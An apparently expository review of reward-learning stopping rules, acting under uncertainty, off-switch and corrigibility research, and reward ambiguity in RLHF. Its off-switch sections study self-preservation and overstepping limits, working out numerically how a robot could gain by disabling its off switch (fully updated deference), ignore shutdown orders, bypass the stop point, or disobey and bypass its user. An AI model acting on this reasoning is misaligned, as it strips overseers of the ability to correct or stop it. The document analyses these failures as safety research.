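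Older guarantees based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, require far more demonstrations. For a limit of 0.1 at 95% confidence, Trinh and colleagues calculate that one would require 1.6 million and another 3.7 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those guarantees do not rely on a posterior. Much of the regret rule's efficiency comes from assuming that its prior and its model of the teacher are accurate.

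They tested part of that trust by making some of the demonstrations suboptimal. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were bad. Premature stops increased faster but stayed below 5% until about 20% were bad. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased. This is a little worrying, since a learner should request more evidence when each piece is less reliable. The robot could not adjust because it assumed a fixed β.

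The researchers also ran a study with 11 people from a university campus, who taught a robot in the grid and driving tasks under each rule without knowing which one was in use. Participants either received a reward function or designed their own, gave demonstrations until the robot signaled that it had enough, and rated the resulting policy from 1 to 5. The limit on regret was 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Held-out rule |
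|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The rule reduced the number of demonstrations by a statistically significant amount in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants used the rating scale differently. With 11 people, the study could also have detected only a large difference. It therefore supports the claim that the rule saves people effort, but does not show whether they prefer the policies it produces.

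With the same limit, the rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teachers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative states instead of random ones. The participants made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task. Both rates are within the range the rule tolerated in simulation.

In the experiments, the robot can tell when it has received enough demonstrations, but not in advance how many it will need. Its confidence is justified only if its model of the teacher is roughly right. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, makes a slightly stronger claim, describing this line of work as showing that an AI system can know with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs.

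### Tests with other types of feedback

Trinh and colleagues left open whether entropy would work as a stopping rule. Larian and colleagues (2025) tested this in a 5-by-5 grid and extended the regret rule to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The robot did not choose its questions, and it received up to 15 demonstrations or 40 items of another feedback type. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

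The bound on regret dropped to nearly zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons, it fell at first and then levelled off above zero, while with corrections it fell further and faster. With emergency stops, which constrain the reward very little, the bound fluctuated without converging, so more presses did not bring the robot closer to deciding that it had enough feedback.

Entropy gave a different ranking. Demonstrations narrowed the posterior over rewards fastest, followed by comparisons and then corrections, while emergency stops hardly narrowed it at all. Yet corrections were better than comparisons at reducing the robot's regret. Larian and colleagues explain that corrections are particularly useful when the task is to reach a goal. Using entropy to measure the robot's progress would therefore have wrongly ranked comparisons above corrections.

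They then scored three stopping rules with F1:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Convergence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The regret rule had a higher F1 score than the entropy rule for every type of feedback. Larian and colleagues attribute this to cases where the robot has found a good policy but is still unsure about the reward. The convergence rule scored fairly close to the regret rule with demonstrations and slightly higher with emergency stops (0.07 against 0.05), although both of those scores are so low that the difference means little. They explain the slightly higher score by saying that the convergence rule could trigger because the feedback was changing so little, even when the policy was bad. But stopping with a bad policy is a false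 positive, which lowers F1 rather than raising it.

The low scores outside the first column are hard to interpret because F1 does not count correct decisions not to stop. Suppose emergency stops bring the robot's regret within the limit in only five runs out of 100. If the robot stops in one of those five and in none of the other 95, it decides correctly 96 times and never stops too soon, but its F1 score is 0.33. A low score may therefore mean that the rule is bad or that the feedback rarely brought regret within the limit. The fluctuating bounds suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the result with emergency stops.

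The choice of thresholds also affected the scores, since each one is an average over a range. For the regret rule, the limits ran from 0.1 to 1.5. A third of them were above 1, so they accepted policies worse than acting at random, whereas Trinh and colleagues considered anything above 0.5 unreasonable. For the entropy rule, Larian and colleagues rescaled entropy into a confidence score:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}.$$

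The thresholds ran from 0.05 to 0.60. In the paper's plot of the first 28 pieces of feedback, average confidence stays below 0.3 for all four types, so the robot would rarely have reached the thresholds of 0.3 or more, which were over half of the total. A user who tuned the threshold might have got much better results. Larian and colleagues also do not specify what counted as a correct stop for the entropy and convergence rules, which have no regret limit.

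A further problem is how they estimated the entropy. The calculation needs the overall probability P(D) of the feedback D, averaged over all reward functions in the prior. They estimated it from m posterior samples with the harmonic mean estimator:

$$\hat P(D) = \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{P(D \mid w_k)} \right)^{-1}.$$

This estimate is correct with unlimited samples but notoriously unstable with a finite number, because the sum gives enormous weight to reward functions that make the feedback very improbable, and samples from the posterior rarely include those functions.

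Suppose two reward functions start out equally likely, and the feedback has probability 0.5 under one and 0.0001 under the other. The correct value of P(D) is 0.25. In 98% of cases, 100 samples will not include the second reward function at all, and the estimate will be 0.5. If the second one turns up once, the estimate falls to 0.01. The estimated entropy is then too high by 1 bit or too low by almost 5. (The printed formula for entropy also has the wrong sign on a constant, but this cancels out of the confidence score.)

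H_max and H_min were the highest and lowest estimates in a few calibration runs, so a single extreme error could have stretched the scale and made every other confidence score look small. The experiment shows that this version of the entropy rule worked badly in one small grid. It is weaker evidence against entropy in general, although the argument that entropy counts harmless uncertainty doesn't depend on the experiment. The experiment also didn't test the information-gain rule, which requires a robot that chooses its own questions.

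### What each rule does when ambiguity remains

The room provides a case for each of three situations.

In the harmless case, the robot is undecided between the careful weights and the variant with the carpet and vase weights swapped. The long way is best under both, even though the entropy is still 1 bit and a question about the carpet and the vase would be informative.

In the harmful case, the robot has compared all three routes, cannot tell whether its owner is careful or cheerful, and will next work in the bare corridor, where a careful owner and a cheerful owner want different paths. Either path has a normalized regret of 2 if the robot chooses it for the wrong type of owner. Comparing the routes again would yield no information.

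In the wrong-model case, the owner is hasty and has β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 10. After 100 comparisons of the carpet and the vase, the robot is almost certain that the owner is careful.

The table shows what the robot does under each rule, assuming an entropy threshold below 1 bit and a small penalty for each question. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the robot applies the held-out rule by setting aside some answers and checking whether the learned reward predicts them.

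| Rule | Harmless ambiguity | Harmful ambiguity | Wrong model of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Stops, rightly | Stops too soon | Stops with a bad policy |
| Held-out | Stops, unless the teacher makes a mistake | Stops too soon | Stops if the wrong reward predicts the answers; otherwise keeps asking |
| Entropy | Asks unnecessary questions | Asks forever | Stops with a bad policy |
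| Information gain | Asks unnecessary questions | Stops too soon | Stops with a bad policy |
| Regret | Stops, rightly | Asks forever, if it calculates regret for the corridor | Stops with a bad policy |

The middle column shows what can happen when a type of feedback is exhausted. Under the information-gain rule, the robot stops because no question is worth asking, even though it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong path. Under the regret rule, it correctly judges that it isn't ready but keeps asking questions that cannot help. The emergency stops in the experiment by Larian and colleagues came close to this.

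A robot that calculated both quantities could tell these situations apart. When the regret bound is high, the robot should ask a question that is still informative. If no question of the current type is informative, it should ask for another type of feedback or feedback from another environment. Here, one emergency stop before the carpet would identify the owner. None of these experiments tested this combination. The robot would still need to plan several questions ahead, because a question that is worth little now can lead to a valuable one.

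The regret rule also depends on the environment the designer specifies. If the robot calculates regret only for the room, its bound is zero for both owners and it stops asking for feedback immediately. That is the right decision for the room, but the robot would still need feedback before working in the corridor. The 95% confidence covers uncertainty about the reward in the specified environment, but not uncertainty about the environment itself.

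In the last column, the regret rule is no safer than the others. All the sampled reward functions are close to the careful weights, so the bound is zero, while the true normalized regret of the long way is 1.83. The held-out rule has a slight advantage here because it compares the robot's predictions with what the teacher did. The hasty owner picks the vase in about a quarter of the comparisons, which a robot with the careful weights would not predict. But the rule would find the same mismatch for a robot that had learned the right weights, so a mismatch does not show that the model is wrong.

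### Does checking after every answer invalidate the bound?

A robot that uses the regret rule checks its bound after every answer and stops the first time the bound is low enough. In ordinary significance testing, a researcher who similarly runs a test after every participant and stops at the first significant result will often find effects that do not exist. Trinh and colleagues do not discuss whether their rule has the same problem.

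Repeated checking does not invalidate the posterior probability itself, as long as the prior and the model of the teacher are right. The robot decides to stop on the basis of the feedback D, and the posterior already takes all of D into account. Whatever feedback led it to stop, the probability that regret is within the limit ε was at least α at that moment, so the average over all such moments is also at least α:

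$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid \text{stopped}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid D)\;\big|\;\text{stopped}\,\big] \ge \alpha.$$

In the case of A and B, the learner starts out 90% sure of A, each answer changes the odds by a factor of nine, and the learner stops once it is at least 95% sure of either reward function. It always stops at odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence. Averaged over all teachers, it is wrong 1.2% of the time, as its confidence implies.

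That average combines an error rate of 0.1% for teachers who want A with one of 11% for teachers who want B. Because the prior already favoured A, one mistaken answer from a teacher who wants B is enough to make the learner stop and choose A. If it always collected ten answers before deciding, it would be wrong about 0.2% of the teachers who want B. People with unusual preferences therefore bear most of the risk of early stopping, and requiring a minimum number of answers before the first check would protect them.

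Repeated checking weakens the allowance for sampling error. The robot draws new reward functions at every check, and the 95% confidence in its bound applies to only one check at a time. Suppose the true probability of excessive regret is just above the permitted 5% at each of 20 checks. With 100 samples per check, the robot has a 3.7% chance of stopping by luck at each check and a 53% chance of doing so at least once. The harm is usually small, because the robot rarely stops by luck when the true probability is well above 5%. If it were 10%, the chance of stopping by luck in 20 checks would be less than 1%.

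A designer can remove most of this error by using more computation, without asking the teacher more questions. To keep the total chance of stopping by luck below 5% over 20 checks, the system needs 99.75% confidence at each check, which is possible with as few as 117 samples.

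## How should a system act if it stops asking while still uncertain?

A robot that stops asking before it knows the reward function has four options. It can act on its best guess, choose a policy that limits the damage if the guess is wrong, keep to a policy that people already accept, or propose an action and let a human decide. The first three rely on what the robot has already learned. Letting a human decide can add information only if the human's decision depends on something the robot doesn't know.

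### Guessing and hedging

Suppose the robot in the room with the vase stops asking when it gives the careful weights a probability of 0.8 and the tidy and hasty weights 0.1 each. The table scores each route in four ways, with the best score in bold.

| Route | Average total | Value-at-risk (α = 0.8) | Average of the worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | −4.50 | −4.08 | −6.16 | **−6.24** |
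| Past the vase | −4.78 | −4.48 | **−5.96** | −7.36 |
| The long way round | **−4.16** | **−3.60** | −6.40 | −8.00 |

The long way is the best route under the most probable reward function and has the highest average score, but it scores −8.00 if the owner is hasty. A robot that plans for the worst case crosses the carpet instead, because that route can't score below −6.24.

The regret rule applied value-at-risk to regret. Applied to the total, value-at-risk is the highest total that the robot is at least 80% sure of reaching. The long way scores better on this measure, which doesn't count how bad the remaining 20% might be. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total over that 20%. For the long way, the tidy and hasty owners make up the worst 20% in equal parts, so the CVaR is (−4.80 − 8.00)/2 = −6.40.

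Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user set the balance between the average and the tail. If V(π, w) is the total reward of policy π under weights w, the robot chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_w[V(\pi, w)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V(\pi, w)].$$

In the room, the robot takes the long way if λ is above 0.42 and walks past the vase if it is below. Switching to the vase route raises the average of the worst 20% by 0.44 and lowers the average reward by 0.62. Value-at-risk would be a poor target for planning, partly because optimizing it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The CVaR version is a linear program, which Brown and colleagues solved for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends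 the approach to continuous states and actions.

The hedged choice looks strange here because the robot walks past the vase despite being 80% sure that its owner minds the vase most. It does this because the careful owner isn't part of the worst 20%. Brown and colleagues warn that a robust policy may not match people's intuitions about safety. Their second version measures each policy against the teacher's demonstrations. If the owner had demonstrated the long way, the vase route could fall short of it by 0.88 and the carpet route by 1.28, so a robot that considered only the tail would take the long way too.

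They tested both versions on two small problems. In one, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and the cost of letting a machine age was usually low but occasionally enormous. A policy that maximized average reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy sometimes replaced parts in the middle stages of ageing and always did in the last. Intermediate settings earned slightly less reward on average but did much better in the worst cases. In the other problem, a demonstration avoided red cells without showing how bad they were. The version that used the demonstration as a baseline avoided red completely at its most cautious setting. The other version took a shortcut through a red cell, since the white cells might be bad too.

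Brown and colleagues scored the policies in both problems on the same distribution of rewards that the planner had used, so the results only show what hedging achieves when that distribution is right. If every plausible reward function is wrong in the same way, the tail of the distribution is also wrong.

Planning purely for the worst case can make a system too cautious. Brown and colleagues describe a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They suggest that a car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but that a robot vacuum cleaner can be less wary of a new floor pattern.

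A system that keeps to an accepted policy relies less on its posterior being accurate. If the robot has taken the long way for a year without complaint, that is evidence that the route is acceptable, even if the robot's model of the teacher is wrong. But the robot gives up any improvement by keeping to this route, and its record provides little evidence about what would be acceptable in a different building.

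### Letting a human decide

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human's decision. Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. The human knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A human who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth

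$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big).$$

The right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or zero.

Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot has reason to wait even without a built-in rule to defer to the off switch because, as in Good's theorem, it gains from free information, here about whether U is positive or negative.

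The result changes if the human can make mistakes. The last column below is for a human who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever is at stake.

| Robot's probability that U is +10 | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

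When the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, it expects the human to block a good action in 9.9% of cases and a bad one in only 0.9%, so it acts without waiting. It waits only when its probability that the action is good is between about 18% and 95%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model instead, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If a human with such habits blocks an action worth +10 one time in ten, they let an action worth −20 through only 1.2% of the time. This hardly moves the upper limit, which stays at about 95%. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

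$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction}).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is its slope. In a correction, the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random.

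Their example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. A robot with no doubt at all will wait only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is imperfect, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

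In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, so a designer can't solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything.

The basic game also has no penalty for using the human's time. At 99% confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 to the expected payoff, so the robot would act without asking if the penalty for an interruption were greater than 0.2. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for asking and for overseeing.

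### Fully updated deference

A robot that waits because it is uncertain may stop waiting once it has learned enough. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game.

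The robot may disable its off switch even before it has learned U. Suppose it is 60% sure that U is +10 and 40% sure that U is −20, and the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 4.6. The robot could instead disable the switch, study the human until it can tell good actions from bad ones with 99% accuracy, and then decide for itself. That plan is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.86, which is more than 4.6, so a robot that foresees this would disable the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result could fail in this way if the robot has other sources of information about U.

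One can argue that the robot is right to do this if its model is correct, because the human then gets 5.86 on average instead of 4.6, and a switch that lowers the human's own reward isn't worth protecting. People want an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong and has made the robot confident in the wrong reward. Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to U being +10 when it is really −20. Acting then gives the human −20, whereas waiting for the same fallible human would have given −2 on average.

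Defenders of the approach answer that the problem is the prior or the model of the teacher, and that a robot whose prior includes the true reward would keep learning towards it. They are right, but this means that uncertainty alone doesn't protect against a badly specified learner. The designer still has to specify how behaviour relates to values, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed a machine can't learn from behaviour alone.

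Others expect full updating to be a long way off, which would leave time to improve the model. The plan worth 5.86 assumes that the robot can learn quickly and without the human's cooperation. If learning takes years, or people stop cooperating with a robot that has disabled its switch, waiting may be the better choice for a long time.

Giving the robot doubts that no evidence could resolve doesn't help, because the robot would learn nothing when someone pressed the switch. It would act on the average of the rewards it considers possible.

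### When the robot has no relevant doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can be uncertain about its goal and still ignore an order to shut down. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe path is worth 1 and a risky path is worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus.

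The faulty robot values the risky path at 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it takes that path whatever it believes about θ. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the human then loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Ordering the robot to shut down, which would be worth zero, doesn't help because the faulty robot prefers to continue under both values of θ. Uncertainty can make a robot accept shutdown only if the robot considers it possible that stopping is better.

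Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the robot is hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe path and shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average.
- If the faulty robot can bypass the place where the human could stop it, it does so, and the average is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so nobody gains anything.
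- Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down works if bypassing the button has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small benefit.

Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss, so the example shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. He recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove. A short program, he argues, is easier to check than an entire prior and reward function. He thinks building such a module is feasible but doesn't settle how to do it.

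*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the learned reward. It ranks safety goals strictly above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone, so its willingness to defer doesn't depend on doubt about what the human wants. Both approaches avoid the problem of fully updated deference, but if the designer gets the safety goals or the rewards wrong, the machine can still resist correction.

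### Obedience while learning

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at every step, uses the orders to infer what the human wants, and may disobey. If its model is right and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With a fallible human, it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

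Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's model is wrong by changing the number of features it considered. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the right model, and still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an owner who dislikes noise might keep ordering the robot off a creaking floor. A robot that doesn't consider noise may treat those orders as mistakes.

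They therefore suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period and use those orders to test whether its features can express what the human wants. The robot learns by choosing the weights that best explain the orders, so it would follow the first order it receives whenever some set of weights makes that order the best action. For each order in the initial period, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had come first. If it would often have refused, its features are probably inadequate, and it keeps obeying indefinitely. With a test period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

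Carey objects that the test can miss other errors. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but when it acts alone it always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders from then on.

### When feedback cannot remove the ambiguity

Permanent ambiguity can give a robot a lasting reason to wait for its owner's decision. Even after comparing all three routes in the room, the robot can't tell whether its owner is careful or cheerful. In the bare corridor, it could take the ten-step path instead of the usual four-step one. Switching is worth −2.16 to a careful owner and +4.38 to a cheerful one. If both are equally likely, switching without asking is worth 1.11 on average, while waiting for the owner's decision is worth 2.19. More comparisons of the same three routes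 would never reduce the advantage of waiting, because they can't show which kind of owner the robot has.

The human's decision helps because the human knows something the robot doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that if the robot's observations already include everything the human observes, the robot loses nothing by never waiting for the human's decision. They also prove that it loses nothing by always waiting if its observations add nothing to the human's.

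In intermediate cases, each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code for deleting the files suits. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

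| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore includes bypassing the user, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

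If the assistant could first tell the user everything it had observed, always waiting would again be among the best plans. But smaller improvements can make the assistant wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases where this happens after the user gains information, or after the assistant becomes able to send one more message.

An owner may also know what they want but fail to use that knowledge when deciding. Suppose the robot that couldn't distinguish the forgetful owner from the indifferent one now proposes to walk past the vase instead of taking the long way. Walking past is worth −0.88 to the forgetful owner, who minds the vase but isn't thinking about it, and +1.20 to the indifferent one. If the two are equally likely, going ahead without waiting for approval is worth 0.16. Waiting would be worth 0.60 if the forgetful owner remembered the vase and refused. But the forgetful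 owner notices only the two steps saved, so both owners approve. Waiting is therefore also worth 0.16, and less if the owner sometimes refuses by accident.

The robot is as uncertain as before, but the veto gives it no information about the part it doesn't know. Mentioning the vase in the proposal might make the owner's decision informative. If it doesn't, the robot has to decide whether a small average gain is worth the risk of a larger loss. A robot that treats the long way as its safe policy would give up the average gain of 0.16 to avoid a possible loss of 0.88.

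## Do language models and assistants face the same problem?

Reward ambiguity affects language models at two stages. During training, a developer fits a reward model to many people's judgements and adjusts the language model until its answers score well. During a conversation, the trained assistant must infer what one user wants, and it may get only one or two chances to ask.

### Scores that mean something only within one prompt

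In the usual training method, an annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability of each choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long text on the theory of deep learning, includes a short proof of what this leaves open. For any function c of the prompt,

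$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so r(x, y) + c(x) fits every possible comparison as well as r(x, y) does. Corrections of a robot have a similar limit, because they compare only trajectories that start in the same state.

The shift is harmless when the system only chooses among answers to the same prompt, because it changes all their rewards by the same amount and the best answer stays the best. Training on a fixed set of prompts is also unaffected, since nothing the model writes can change c(x). Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank the answers correctly, which is an even weaker requirement.

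The shift matters when a system compares scores from different prompts. Suppose an assistant sends a question to a human expert whenever its best answer scores below zero. Its best answer to a medical question has a true reward of −1, and its best answer to a cooking question has a true reward of +1. If the learned reward adds 2 to every medical answer and subtracts 2 from every cooking answer, the assistant answers the medical question itself and sends the cooking question to the expert. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cannot reveal this error, because both scores shift by the same amount.

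The prompt-dependent term c(x) also matters when an assistant decides whether to ask the user a question, because the user's reply becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose a guess is worth 0.5 on average, while asking first leads to an answer worth 1, minus 0.2 for the user's trouble. Asking is then better by 0.3. But if the learned reward adds 1 to answers to the original prompt and nothing to answers after a reply, guessing scores 1.5 and asking scores 0.8, so the assistant guesses. Annotators could prevent this by comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt, because c(x) would then cancel.

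### Pooling people who want different things

Developers usually combine the judgements of many annotators without giving the reward model data on who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgements but does not reach the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and facts that only they could see.

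Their example is a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of the customers value essay advice at 1 and grant information at 0, while the other 20% value essay advice at 0 and grant information at 10. Grant information is worth more on average (2 versus 0.8), but essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers essay advice by 1.39 and makes Boltzmann mistakes with β = 1 would also choose it 80% of the time. With a million more answers, the company could estimate the 80% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which population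 it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. For example, 60% of annotators might like short answers best, then medium, then long, while the other 40% prefer medium, then long, then short.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats long | Average |
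|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the short one. If the developer had left out the long answers, the short one would have won. The majority could also make the short answer win by pretending to prefer long answers to medium ones, which would cut the medium answer's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

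Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalizing answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A wide range shows that users disagree, but it doesn't show which users hold which view.

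Asking annotators to rank three or more answers can reveal more than asking them to compare two. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. If each annotator compares only one pair, the two populations give the same results, but full rankings show whether A or B is always in the middle. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows more generally that a finite number of two-way comparisons per user cannot identify users' hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users, while rankings of three or more answers can.

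A developer who knows the groups must still decide how to serve them. Chidambaram and colleagues train a model for each type of annotator and then look for a single policy that minimizes the worst-off type's regret. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead aims for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off.

### Choosing which answers to label

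A developer who pays for every label would like to skip those that teach the model little. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, give a test for this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. For a pair of answers, let v be the difference between their feature vectors. The system requests a label only if

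$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v} > \Gamma, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} v_i v_i^\top.$$

The left side measures how poorly the pairs labelled so far cover the direction v. With λ = 1 and differences of length one, it starts at 1 and falls to 1/√(1 + n) after n labels in the same direction. If Γ = 0.1, the system stops asking about that direction after 99 labels. The value stays at 1 for a direction at right angles to all the labelled differences, so the test would detect the gap if a robot owner's answers never involved the vase.

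The threshold also determines whether skipping a label is safe. With high probability, the system overestimates an answer's advantage by at most a known multiple of the left side. Ji and colleagues choose Γ so that this error is smaller than Δ, the smallest gap between the best answer to any prompt and an answer that is not among the best. So whenever the system skips a label, the answer it picked must be one of the best. The number of labels is at most of order d²/Δ² and the total regret is at most of order d²/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive.

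This is a rare guarantee that covers both the number of questions and the quality of the behaviour, but it relies on strong assumptions. The features must be known and the reward linear in them. The gap Δ must be positive and known in advance, although Ji and colleagues suggest searching over possible values if it is unknown. Two answers to an essay prompt may differ by one comma, which would make Δ tiny. For a model that describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, d²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion even at Δ = 0.1. This is an upper bound, so the system may need fewer labels, but it is too large to help a developer plan how many to collect.

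Ji and colleagues therefore built a practical version, active direct preference optimization (ADPO), and state that their theory does not cover it. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and derives the reward from the language model's own probabilities. ADPO requests a label when the gap between the rewards of two answers is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction of which is better. (The printed formula swaps these two cases, but the text and the results agree with this version.) At the main experiment's threshold of 1.5, ADPO requests a label unless the model gives one answer at least an 82% chance of being preferred.

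They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs and scored it on six standard benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |

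The last 26,000 labels hardly improved ordinary DPO, so many of them were redundant for these benchmarks. The claim that ADPO does better has weaker support. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, full DPO is ahead by 0.3 points on average. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, but they don't measure whether people like the answers.

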